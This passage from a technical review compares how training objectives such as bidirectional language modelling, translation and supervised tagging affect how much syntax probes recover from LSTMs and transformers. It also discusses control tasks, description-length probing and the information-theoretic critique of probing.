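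A model can also prefer the right sentence without using the grammar being tested. "Are numerous" is a far more common phrase than "is numerous", so a model could prefer "The cats are numerous" without using the plural subject. To check for this, Warstadt and colleagues also compared probabilities only at the critical word, given the words before it. The two methods gave similar results on many sets but diverged on some. Averages over a phenomenon can also mislead. A model that had learned the general rule for question words would succeed both when the bad sentence lacked a gap that it needed and when it contained a gap that it shouldn't have, but in some sets all the models more or less succeeded in the first case and failed in the second.

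Minimal pairs can be used to compare fewer pretraining objectives than probes can. A next-word model gives the probability of a sentence directly. For a masked-word model, researchers usually hide each word in turn and add up the log probabilities, but this sum is not the log probability of the sentence. The encoder of a translation system assigns no probability to its input, so CoVe, which is taken from such an encoder, can be tested with edge probing but not with BLiMP.

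Probing and minimal-pair tests sometimes give different results. Of the probing studies that Graichen and colleagues checked, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial differences between phenomena, whereas minimal-pair scores vary sharply by phenomenon. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) and found that the syntactic features recovered by probes did not predict how well a model did on targeted tests of syntax.

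## Which objective teaches the most syntax when text and network are the same?

Zhang and Bowman (2018) and Liu et al. (2019) were two early attempts to answer this question directly. Both used LSTMs, which transformers have since replaced, so their exact rankings are mostly of historical interest. Their designs are still worth knowing in detail because they first revealed several possible explanations for the results other than the training objective.

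### Four objectives on the same news text

Zhang and Bowman compared language modelling, translation, skip-thought and autoencoding. They added 58 million English sentences from news discussions to their corpus of 5 million sentence pairs, and made training sets of 1, 5, 15 and 63 million sentences. They trained translation models only on the two smallest sets, since the added text had no German translations.

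The networks were about as similar as the objectives allow. Each encoder was a two-layer LSTM with 500 dimensions in each direction, and the BiLM combined a forward and a backward network of 500 dimensions each. Zhang and Bowman also trained a forward-only language model with 1,000 dimensions. They tried the encoder–decoder objectives with and without attention, which gives the decoder access to the vector of every input word. They then probed every network for parts of speech and CCG supertags, using a classifier with one hidden layer.

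The table gives the percentage of correct labels after pretraining on 5 million sentences. Each figure is for the better LSTM layer and the better of the versions with and without attention, where both exist. In the last two columns, the probe trained on only 1 percent of the labelled sentences, a few hundred.

| Objective | Part of speech | Supertags | Part of speech, 1% of labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
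|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLM | 96.6 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
| Forward-only language model | 94.7 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 74.3 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 85.4 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 71.6 | 81.8 | 62.3 |

The BiLM leads in every column. Even when trained on 1 million sentences, it scored 96.4 on parts of speech and 92.5 on supertags, beating translation trained on 5 million sentences and skip-thought trained on 63 million (95.6 and 90.3). But it beat translation by only 0.4 and 0.3 points, and Zhang and Bowman report a single trained network for each setting, so it's hard to know whether a second training run would have kept the order. The margins grow to 0.9 and 1.6 points when the probe has 1 percent of the labels. That is somewhat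 better evidence, although scores are also noisier with so few labels. Two untrained networks with different random weights differed by 1.1 points on supertags.

Other work suggests that the gap is small. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) collected pairs of part-of-speech results, each pair from the same paper and dataset. Translation and language modelling scored similarly, while translation scored much higher than autoencoding.

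Increasing the training text from 1 million to 63 million sentences raised the BiLM's scores by only about half a point on each task. Skip-thought rose from 90.8 to 95.6 on parts of speech and from 84.4 to 90.3 on supertags, and it was the only objective whose scores had not levelled off. Zhang and Bowman note that their language models read sentences in order and carried their state from one sentence to the next, so they resemble a skip-thought model whose encoder and decoder share weights. Skip-thought has more weights to train, which may be why it needs more text. A ranking at one text size therefore reflects both how fast an objective teaches syntax and how much it can eventually teach.

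Zhang and Bowman's result holds for next-word prediction in both directions combined, but not for the forward-only language model. On supertags, the forward-only model scored eight points below translation, and even with 63 million sentences it reached only 84.9, just under an untrained bidirectional network. It had learned some syntax, since it beat the untrained network by 12 points when labels were scarce. But it had no access to later words, which often determine whether a verb's category includes an object. Parts of speech depend less on later words, and on those it came within two points of the BiLM. If Zhang and Bowman had tested only a forward model, they would have concluded that translation teaches more syntax.

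Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained next-word, masked-word and translation models on the same news text, with the same architecture and starting weights. For a given occurrence of a word, they found the occurrences with the most similar vectors and checked whether these had the same supertag. They also split each supertag into the parts that concern earlier and later words. In the next-word model, information about the earlier part built up over the lower layers, then faded as the upper layers shifted toward predicting the next word. A next-word model's top layer can therefore be poor in syntax on both sides, because it has no access to the words on the right and has lost some of the information about those on the left.

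### Why does an untrained network score so well?

Surprisingly, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best BiLM on parts of speech (93.8 against 97.0) and about 8 points on supertags (85.4 against 93.1).

With the full set of labels, a probe can get more than half of the benefit of context from an untrained network. On supertags, assigning each word its most common tag scores 71.6 percent, which is about the most a probe can get from the word alone. The untrained network scores 13.8 points above that and the best BiLM 21.5 points above it, so 64 percent of the gain was available without pretraining. On parts of speech, the share was 55 percent. When the probe is trained on only 1 percent of the labels, the untrained network falls to 62.0 percent on supertags, slightly below the 62.3 percent of the most-common-tag rule, while the BiLM trained on 63 million sentences still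 scores 83.9 percent. The untrained network's share of the gain drops to nothing, even though the networks are the same and only the probe's training data has shrunk.

Zhang and Bowman attribute this to memorisation. Random weights still mix neighbouring vectors in a fixed way, so each state contains traces of nearby words. With some 40,000 labelled sentences, a probe can memorise the tags that go with many particular combinations of words. With a few hundred, it has seen too few combinations for this to work.

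They tested the explanation with a word-identity task, in which the probe receives the network's state at one word and has to name the word a fixed number of places away. For example, if the probe receives the state at "running" in "Soon she was running the office" and has to name the word two places back, the correct answer is "she". The targets were about 1,000 words that each occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the *Wall Street Journal* text. Every trained network did worse on this task than the untrained one.

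The untrained network's states reveal the neighbouring words best, but it does worse at tags than the BiLM and the translation encoder. If trained networks scored well on tags only because their states reveal the neighbouring words, the untrained network should score best. The BiLM and the translation encoder must therefore contain something else that the probe can use, which suggests that training has sorted words by grammatical role and not merely preserved them. This seems to explain the difference between trained and untrained networks, but memorisation may still add to a trained network's score, since trained states also carry some information about neighbouring words.

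Voita and colleagues explain why training should make word identity harder to recover. Training preserves information that helps a network's predictions, and because each vector has limited room, other details get lost. An untrained network has no such pressure to discard its input. In their own transformers, the amount of information each vector lost about its own word depended on the objective. Word identity faded steadily through the layers of the next-word model and much less in the translation encoder, where the decoder still needs it to translate the word. In the masked-word model, it faded and then returned in the top two layers, where it is needed again to predict the word. They did not run the test on an untrained transformer, so this is only a plausible interpretation of Zhang and Bowman's result.

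Untrained networks also help check claims about layers. All of Zhang and Bowman's networks except the BiLM encoded parts of speech better in the first layer than in the second, and so did the untrained network (93.8 against 90.3). They conclude that the pattern may come from stacking LSTMs rather than from the training objective. The word-identity task supports this, since adjacent words were easier to identify from the first layer and distant words tended to be easier to identify from the second, most clearly in the untrained networks. Giving the probe fewer labelled examples is only one way to distinguish learned syntax from the effects of architecture and memorisation, but it was enough here.

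### A prediction at every word

Zhang and Bowman caution that language models and taggers both work word by word, which suggests another possible reason for the BiLM's lead. A language model makes a prediction from each word's vector, and training corrects that vector directly when the prediction is wrong. In a translation model, the decoder makes the predictions, so corrections reach the encoder's vectors only through the decoder.

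The BiLM may win only because its objective resembles tagging. If so, the result reflects the choice of probing tasks as much as the objectives. Alternatively, a correction at every word may be a better way to learn sentence structure, in which case the advantage is real and should also appear in tests that look nothing like tagging.

The attention results are mixed evidence on this point. Attention gives corrections a more direct path to each word's vector. With 5 million training sentences, it raised the second layer of the translation encoder from 92.9 to 96.0 on parts of speech and from 89.6 to 92.2 on supertags, as one would expect if direct corrections help. But it lowered the second layer of skip-thought from 86.1 to 76.4 on parts of speech with the same amount of data. A decoder that predicts the neighbouring sentence may need little information about the individual words of the current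 one, but Zhang and Bowman did not test that.

A later study, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), separates the two explanations better. It trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sentences and checked which grammatical rule each model adopted. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question, which English does by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. In the training questions, moving the *first* auxiliary always gives the same result, so the data fit both rules. The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". A model that follows sentence structure produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while a model that follows word order begins with "Doesn't".

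Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives, two of which differ in almost nothing except where the model is corrected. Suppose that a statement, a marker and the matching question form a sequence of 21 tokens, and the question starts at the twelfth. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's penalty at token $i$, which is the negative log of the probability it gave that token after reading the earlier ones. Ordinary language modelling minimises

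$$\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_{21},$$

while their version of "prefix" language modelling uses the same kind of network and the same preceding context but adds up only $\ell_{12}$ to $\ell_{21}$. In other words, it never has to predict the statement. Over five tasks, including German questions, passives and verb agreement, only ordinary language modelling led consistently to the structural rule.

The study uses no probe and needs no word labels, so a resemblance between objective and probing task can't explain this result. It suggests that predicting every word helps a network find sentence structure. However, the models were small (six layers, for example), and the sentences came from simple grammars. The study also measures which of two rules a model prefers when the data fit both, not how much syntax a probe can recover from a model trained on news.

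### Twelve training signals on one small corpus

Zhang and Bowman left out objectives that use grammatical labels. For their controlled test, Liu and colleagues trained twelve networks with ELMo's architecture on the Penn Treebank. One was a BiLM, and the other eleven learned from human annotation, such as parts of speech, supertags or the links between words. Liu and colleagues then applied linear probes for nine target tasks, whose labels came mostly from other text.

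The table shows six of the twelve, along with an untrained network and, in the last row, the original ELMo. The probe used a learned mixture of layers. "Naming links" is arc classification and "finding links" is arc prediction, both tested on web text.

| Pretraining signal | Part of speech | Finding links | Naming links | Entities | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLM | 86.8 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 58.5 | 66.49 |
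| Naming links | 90.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 53.0 | 66.07 |
| Supertags | 90.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 49.1 | 66.06 |
| Parts of speech | 90.8 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 53.5 | 65.13 |
| Finding links | 85.8 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 62.43 |
| Conjuncts (the parts joined by "and") | 77.0 | 81.0 | 73.9 | 41.0 | 56.92 |
| None (untrained) | 78.6 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 34.3 | 54.42 |
| BiLM, 800 million words | 95.1 | 86.6 | 91.7 | 82.9 | 78.90 |

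Liu and colleagues conclude that the BiLM is the most effective objective on average. It does have the highest average, but its lead over supertagging is 0.43 points and comes from one task, recognising entities such as the names of people and places, where it is 9.4 points ahead. Over the other eight tasks, supertagging leads by 0.7 points. On the three syntactic tasks in the table, supertagging averages 88.0 and the BiLM 86.4, even though none of the nine target tasks is supertagging. On this text, then, training on grammatical labels taught more syntax than the BiLM objective did.

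The overall order also depends on the choice of layers. If each task uses whichever layer or mixture works best, supertagging averages 68.4 and the BiLM 67.1. Supertagging leads almost entirely because its network's second layer scores 25.2 on detecting grammatical errors, while its mixture of layers scores 4.5. I would not put much weight on either ordering.

The BiLM's advantage on entities seems to come from its word vectors. Its best single layer on average was layer 0, which has no context. That layer averaged 66.53, slightly above the mixture that includes the two LSTM layers. In the supertagging network, layer 0 averaged only 56.70 and the mixture 66.06, so context made up nearly all of the almost ten-point gap between the two networks' word vectors. Liu and colleagues infer that the BiLM's early generality comes from information about individual words. The entity scores fit this well,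 since layer 0 alone scores 56.1 in the BiLM and 32.3 in the supertagging network. A likely reason is that a network trained to predict words must tell thousands of them apart, including names, whereas a supertagger can treat most names alike.

Layer 0 of the small BiLM scored surprisingly high on one target task, which asks for the role of a preposition. With a vector that ignores context, a probe can do no better than learn the most common role of each preposition, so the limit is the same for all context-free vectors. Those of GloVe, BERT, the OpenAI model and three versions of ELMo all scored between 37.7 and 42.1, while layer 0 of the small BiLM scored 50.9. Either all the others fell well short of the limit, or some context reached this layer. The published scores don't show which, so they leave some doubt about the claim that the BiLM learned only about words. The claim that its lead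 isn't syntactic doesn't depend on this, because it follows from the scores on the separate tasks.

The BiLM's upper layers helped more when it was trained on more text. In the original ELMo, layer 0 averaged 64.40 and the mixture of layers averaged 78.90, so context added 14.5 points, compared with nothing when the BiLM was trained on the Treebank alone. In Zhang and Bowman's study, a BiLM trained on 1 million sentences already scored about 21 points above the most-common-tag rule on supertags. The Treebank probably has too few sentences for a network to learn much grammar from word prediction, whereas labels mark the grammar directly.

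### When the objective resembles the probe

Liu and colleagues' table shows how much related tasks help each other. For each of the three syntactic tasks, the best training signal on Treebank text was the same task with Treebank labels. A network trained to find links in *Wall Street Journal* sentences scored 91.7 at finding links in web text, while ELMo, trained on 800 million words, scored 86.6. Closely related tasks also helped. Seven other kinds of annotation, including supertags, parts of speech and the phrases around a word, beat the small BiLM at naming links.

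Two tasks need more than the same annotation to count as related here. Finding the links between words and naming those links use the same parse trees, but a network trained to find links scored 84.2 at naming them, below the BiLM. Finding links teaches a network which words belong together, but naming them requires distinguishing subjects from objects, and supertagging gives a network more practice at that.

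An objective may therefore rank highly because it resembles the probing task, not because it teaches more syntax. Reporting each task separately shows whether an objective also wins on tasks unlike itself. By that standard, the BiLM's result in Zhang and Bowman's study is more impressive than the supervised results in Liu and colleagues' study. The BiLM was pretrained to predict words and tested on supertagging, which is a fairly different task, whereas the supervised models were both pretrained and tested on labeling links between words.

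When a network trains on two objectives in turn, the results depend on more than how similar the tasks are. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) started from RoBERTa, a masked-word model, and trained it further on various labelled tasks before testing it on others. Supertagging, which was very useful on the Treebank, tended to make the final results worse. It also lowered scores on the probing tasks most like masked-word prediction, which involve spotting altered sentences. This suggests that the network was forgetting what it had learned in pretraining.

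Together, the two LSTM studies suggest that, among objectives that need no grammatical labels, word prediction in both directions makes syntax easiest to recover, with translation close behind and autoencoding well behind. They also suggest that when a small corpus is fully labeled, training on the labels teaches more syntax than word prediction on the same sentences, though word prediction can use far more text.

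### Do the rankings hold for transformers?

Later studies repeat parts of these comparisons with transformers. The closest is *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024). It compares five models trained on the same United Nations documents and film subtitles in six languages, with the same vocabulary, layer sizes and number of updates. Two models had an encoder and a decoder. One of these learned to translate, and the other learned denoising, which means restoring text with some words hidden. The other three had a single stack of layers. One learned next-word prediction, one learned masked-word prediction, and one learned next-word prediction on sentences followed by their translations.

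On English parts of speech, probes of the frozen models gave these scores:

| Network | Objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Translation | 92.2 |
| Encoder and decoder | Denoising | 78.9 |
| Single stack | Next-word prediction | 69.1 |
| Single stack | Next-word prediction with translations | 63.0 |
| Single stack | Masked-word prediction | 37.9 |

This only appears to reverse Zhang and Bowman's ranking, because there is no BiLM here and the next-word model reads in one direction only, like the forward model that translation had also beaten on supertags. In the first two rows, which make the fairest comparison, translation won in all six languages. This agrees with the older result that translation teaches more than reconstructing the input. Adding translations to a single-stack model didn't help, so Li and colleagues conclude that the best objective depends on the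 architecture. They call their evidence tentative because they pretrained each model only once.

The low scores in the single-stack rows need a different explanation. Context-free GloVe vectors scored 83.9 on English web text in Liu and colleagues' study, so a masked-word model that scores 37.9 does much worse than a probe could do from word identity alone. Li and colleagues probed only the last layer, where next-word models in particular have discarded much about the current word. They also trained the probes for ten passes at a fixed, low learning rate, which may have been too little. When they trained the whole network on the tagging task instead of just the probe, the masked-word model reached 96.0, level with the translation model. They suspect that the encoder–decoder models' advantage could be "an artifact of training limitations".

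Comparisons of released transformers are less helpful. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) found that T5, which was trained to restore hidden stretches of text, handled grammatical transformations more consistently than BART, which was trained to reconstruct the full text. The two models also differ in training data and settings, so the paper does not attribute the gap to the objective and proposes training models that differ only in their objective. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022) compared BERT models trained with different objectives and found comparable probing scores even for objectives with no linguistic motivation, which is hard to reconcile with any strict ranking of objectives.

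## Is a high score earned by the model or by the probe?

A probe is also a trained model, so with enough labelled examples it can learn the task itself and use the representation only to identify the words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to pair the word "walk" with the label "verb". The probe can score well this way without any information about the role of "walk" in the sentence.

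Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of probe matters. Their standard probe is linear, so its score for each label is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. On tasks where the linear probe did poorly, they tried stronger probes on the same frozen ELMo vectors. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the numbers in more complex ways, and an LSTM probe also uses the vectors of other words. The table shows two of these tasks: detecting grammatical errors, and labelling a word's "great-grandparent", the phrase three levels above it in the parse tree.

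| Probe on ELMo | Error detection | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.37 | 67.50 |
| One hidden layer | 47.45 | 78.80 |
| Small LSTM | 48.90 | 84.96 |
| Large bidirectional LSTM with a hidden layer | 48.34 | 90.38 |

The hidden-layer probe and the small LSTM have almost the same number of parameters, so comparing them helps to explain the gains. On error detection the two score about the same, so Liu and colleagues conclude that ELMo's vectors contained the information but the linear probe was too weak to extract it. On great-grandparent labels the LSTM is 6 points ahead, and the researchers infer that ELMo had not captured the necessary information. That inference may be too strong, because the LSTM could have combined partial information from the vectors of earlier words. Either way, the probe accounts for some of the 84.96 score.

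These effects are as large as the differences between models. With a linear probe, BERT-large scored 46.46 on error detection, 17 points above ELMo, but ELMo scored 47.45 when the probe had a hidden layer. A low score is also hard to interpret because, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent.

### Control tasks and selectivity

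Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking how well a probe does when there is no grammar to find. They started from part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank. For each distinct word they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Running" might always be a preposition and "office" always an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word, and it can do no better than chance on words it did not meet in training. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

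$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

These are the results for the first LSTM layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from memorisation. Shrinking the layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not help here.

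But selectivity alone isn't enough to choose a probe. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical head. In the control version, each word has a fixed, arbitrary rule that attaches it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A hidden-layer probe found 92.3 percent of the real links and 93.0 percent of the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0 percent of the real links. Hewitt and Liang accept that the hidden-layer probe's extra 3.3 points may be real syntax that the bilinear probe can't extract.

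Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task itself. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves it as well as anything can, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn words that way. They add that the control task removes ambiguity, because it always gives the same tag to a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English.

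Control accuracy also depends on the representation. The same linear probe scores 71.2 on control labels with ELMo's first layer, 65.2 with its second, and 75.7 with an untrained LSTM. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5 on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. That gap made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that success on arbitrary labels is entirely due to the probe.

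Selectivity can be seriously misleading when comparing objectives. A control label depends only on the word, so a representation that makes words easy to identify raises control accuracy and lowers selectivity. Voita and colleagues found that translation encoders keep more word identity than next-word models do, so a translation encoder could have lower selectivity even if it encoded grammar equally well.

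A probe can have high selectivity even on a network that has learned nothing about context. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained LSTM that ran on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Researchers still use selectivity, sometimes with too much confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

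Belinkov notes that control tasks test memorisation of words, so it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. A control needs to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

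### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. They imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their "online" version she does it as follows:

1. She sends a small first block of labels without any prediction. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
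2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose the first block has $n$ labels and there are $N$ in total. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label of example $j$, before Bob received it. The description length is then

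$$L = n\log_2 K+\sum_{j=n+1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{p_j}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 words each have one of four possible tags, so encoding a tag without predicting it takes 2 bits. With model A's vectors, the probe uses 1 bit per tag after 100 examples and half a bit after 400. With model B's vectors, the probe is still at chance after 100 examples but also uses half a bit by 400.

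| Bits (invented) | First 100 tags | Next 300 | Last 600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 300 | 300 | 800 |
| Model B | 200 | 600 | 300 | 1,100 |

A probe trained on all the labels might score the same on both models, even though the tags are easier to learn from model A. Zhang and Bowman's test with 1 percent of the labels worked on the same principle. Online coding combines many training-set sizes into one number, so researchers don't have to choose one size. Voita and Titov also tested a variational version, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

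On ELMo's first LSTM layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on control tags. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the context-free layer, accuracy was *higher* for the control tags (96.3% against 93.7%), although they still took more kilobits (302 against 173). Voita and Titov treat this as a failure of accuracy as a measure. I think that is a little unfair, because a context-free vector can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, while its control tag never changes. So the control tags are more predictable from the word alone, even though they take longer to learn.

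Their comparison of trained and untrained networks is more useful here. It uses the edge-probing tasks and the same kind of untrained ELMo as Tenney and colleagues. Each cell below gives the figures for the context-free layer, the first untrained layer and the first trained layer. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show how much of the gain from context the untrained network already provides.

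| Task | Accuracy | Kilobits (online) | Untrained share, accuracy | Untrained share, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 | 68% | 62% |
| Dependencies | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 | 72% | 68% |
| Constituents | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 | 16% | 12% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 | 31% | 9% |

The untrained network does less well on every task when measured by description length, but the difference is large only for semantic roles. Voita and Titov say that the gain from context is at least twice as large in the trained network. This is true of the compression ratios they use, which divide the number of bits needed to encode the labels without predicting them by the description length. It isn't true for parts of speech or dependencies when the gain is measured in bits.

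Description length seems more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed only the probe's random seed, ELMo's first LSTM layer was more accurate with one seed (97.48 against 97.31) and the second layer with another (97.48 against 97.38), but the first layer had the shorter description every time. The online and variational versions of description length usually agree, but not always. On coreference with ELMo's second layer, the online description is shorter for the trained network than for the untrained one (55 against 65 kilobits), while the variational description is slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3).

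The result also depends on choices the researcher makes in advance. In the variational version, the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher assumes are likely. The online version avoids this assumption, but its total code length depends on the type of probe and the number of labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses online coding, updating the probe in batches of 10 examples.

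### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues also make a more basic objection. If the purpose of probing is to measure how much information a representation contains about the labels, they argue, researchers know the answer before they start. The argument has four steps:

1. The information that a representation $R$ gives about a label $T$ is their mutual information, $I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$. This is the uncertainty about the label before one sees $R$, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.
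2. Processing can't add information. The network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. Its weights do contain knowledge from pretraining, but they are the same for every sentence, so they say nothing extra about the labels of this one.
3. Different sentences give different vectors. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so the chance of an exact match is essentially zero. In principle, then, one can recover $S$ from $R$, and step 2 applied in reverse gives $I(T;S)\le I(T;R)$.
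4. Therefore $I(T;R)=I(T;S)$. The representations contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does.

An untrained network usually meets these conditions too. If the score were mutual information, then the difference $\Delta_k$ between two objectives would be zero on every task. Probing would measure how well English sentences determine their labels and nothing about the models.

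The argument also reverses the usual advice to keep probes simple. Let $H_q(T\mid R)$ be the average number of bits per label that a probe $q$ needs on test data. A probe can't need fewer bits than the true uncertainty, so

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R),$$

and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 probes of varying depth and size for each setting and kept the best. English parts of speech start with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Multilingual BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits, and context-free fastText vectors left 0.39. Context was thus worth only 0.16 bits, or 4 percent of the total. For naming dependencies in English it was worth 12 percent, the largest gain on that task in any of their eleven languages.

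Pimentel and colleagues' own results show the limits of the argument. In Basque, BERT left more uncertainty about parts of speech than fastText did (0.36 bits against 0.29), and it beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to limited training data, so even with strong probes, they were measuring what a probe could learn from the available labels.

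Step 3 also fails for an important type of comparison, in which the probe receives only a next-word model's vector for a single word. The model's full sequence of vectors still identifies the sentence, but the vector for one word doesn't depend on the words after it, so the probe has less information than the sentence contains. Part of the forward-only model's deficit on supertags may therefore come from missing information that no probe could recover.

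For other comparisons, the best reply is that probing measures how *easily* a probe can extract information. A phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same information, but only the second makes it easy to look up who has a given number. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this interpretation but objected that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction, and they asked future work to do so.

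Description length is one such definition. Another, from *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), is the information that an ideal learner could extract from the representations after seeing a given number of labelled examples. This value is zero with no examples and reaches the mutual information with unlimited examples. Two models can therefore reach the same final value at different rates. On this view, the objection is right about unlimited examples, but comparisons of pretraining objectives concern how much can be extracted from a limited number.

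Ease also depends on the type of probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes under tighter and looser limits on their complexity. For English parts of speech, vectors that only identified the word beat all the contextual models under the tightest limits, but ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best under looser ones. This makes sense, since looking up each word's label in a dictionary already gets 86 percent right. The researchers recommend harder tasks. When the probe had to recover the whole dependency tree in English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40 on a measure that combines accuracy and simplicity.

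Two probes with the same number of parameters can differ in power. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) took a linear probe that reconstructs a sentence's syntax tree from the distances between word vectors, and made its distance formula non-linear without adding parameters. The share of tree links recovered from multilingual BERT rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 percent in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 percent in Tamil. They suspect that the new formula works because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism. If so, using the same probe to compare two architectures may favor one of them.

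### Does the probe's contribution cancel?

Researchers who compare objectives don't need to know how much of each score the probe earned. They need only the difference between two scores, and the probe might contribute equally to both. As a simplification, let each score be the sum of a part $m$ due to the model and a part $c$ that the probe adds. Then

$$s(A)-s(B)=[m(A)-m(B)]+[c(A)-c(B)].$$

If the probe adds the same amount to both models, the second bracket is zero. If it doesn't, the result can be wrong in sign as well as size. The numbers below are invented:

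| Invented case | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to the model | 80 | 76 | +4 |
| Score if the probe adds 10 to both | 90 | 86 | +4 |
| Score if it adds 10 to A and 16 to B | 90 | 92 | −2 |

No experiment can observe $m$ directly, because every score depends on both the representation and the probe. But experiments can test whether replacing a simple probe with a stronger one benefits all representations equally. Hewitt and Liang ran both kinds of probe on three representations. Each cell gives the score for the linear or bilinear probe, then the score for the probe with one hidden layer, with the gain in brackets.

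| Representation | Parts of speech | Finding heads |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 → 97.1 (+0.8) | 79.9 → 86.5 (+6.6) |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 → 97.3 (+0.1) | 89.7 → 92.5 (+2.8) |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 → 97.0 (+0.4) | 84.5 → 89.5 (+5.0) |

The stronger probe helps most where the simple probe did worst, so it narrows the gaps between representations. The representations keep the same order on finding heads, but on parts of speech the untrained network moves from 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer to 0.1 points above it, though changing the random seed can shift such scores by about as much.

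Correcting for the probe can also reverse a ranking. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer is 0.6 points more accurate than its second on parts of speech, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because word identity is easier to decode from it. But the first layer does better on Voita and Titov's measure, with 96 kilobits to the second's 115 (lower is better). The two corrections disagree, so neither can simply replace accuracy as the true ranking.

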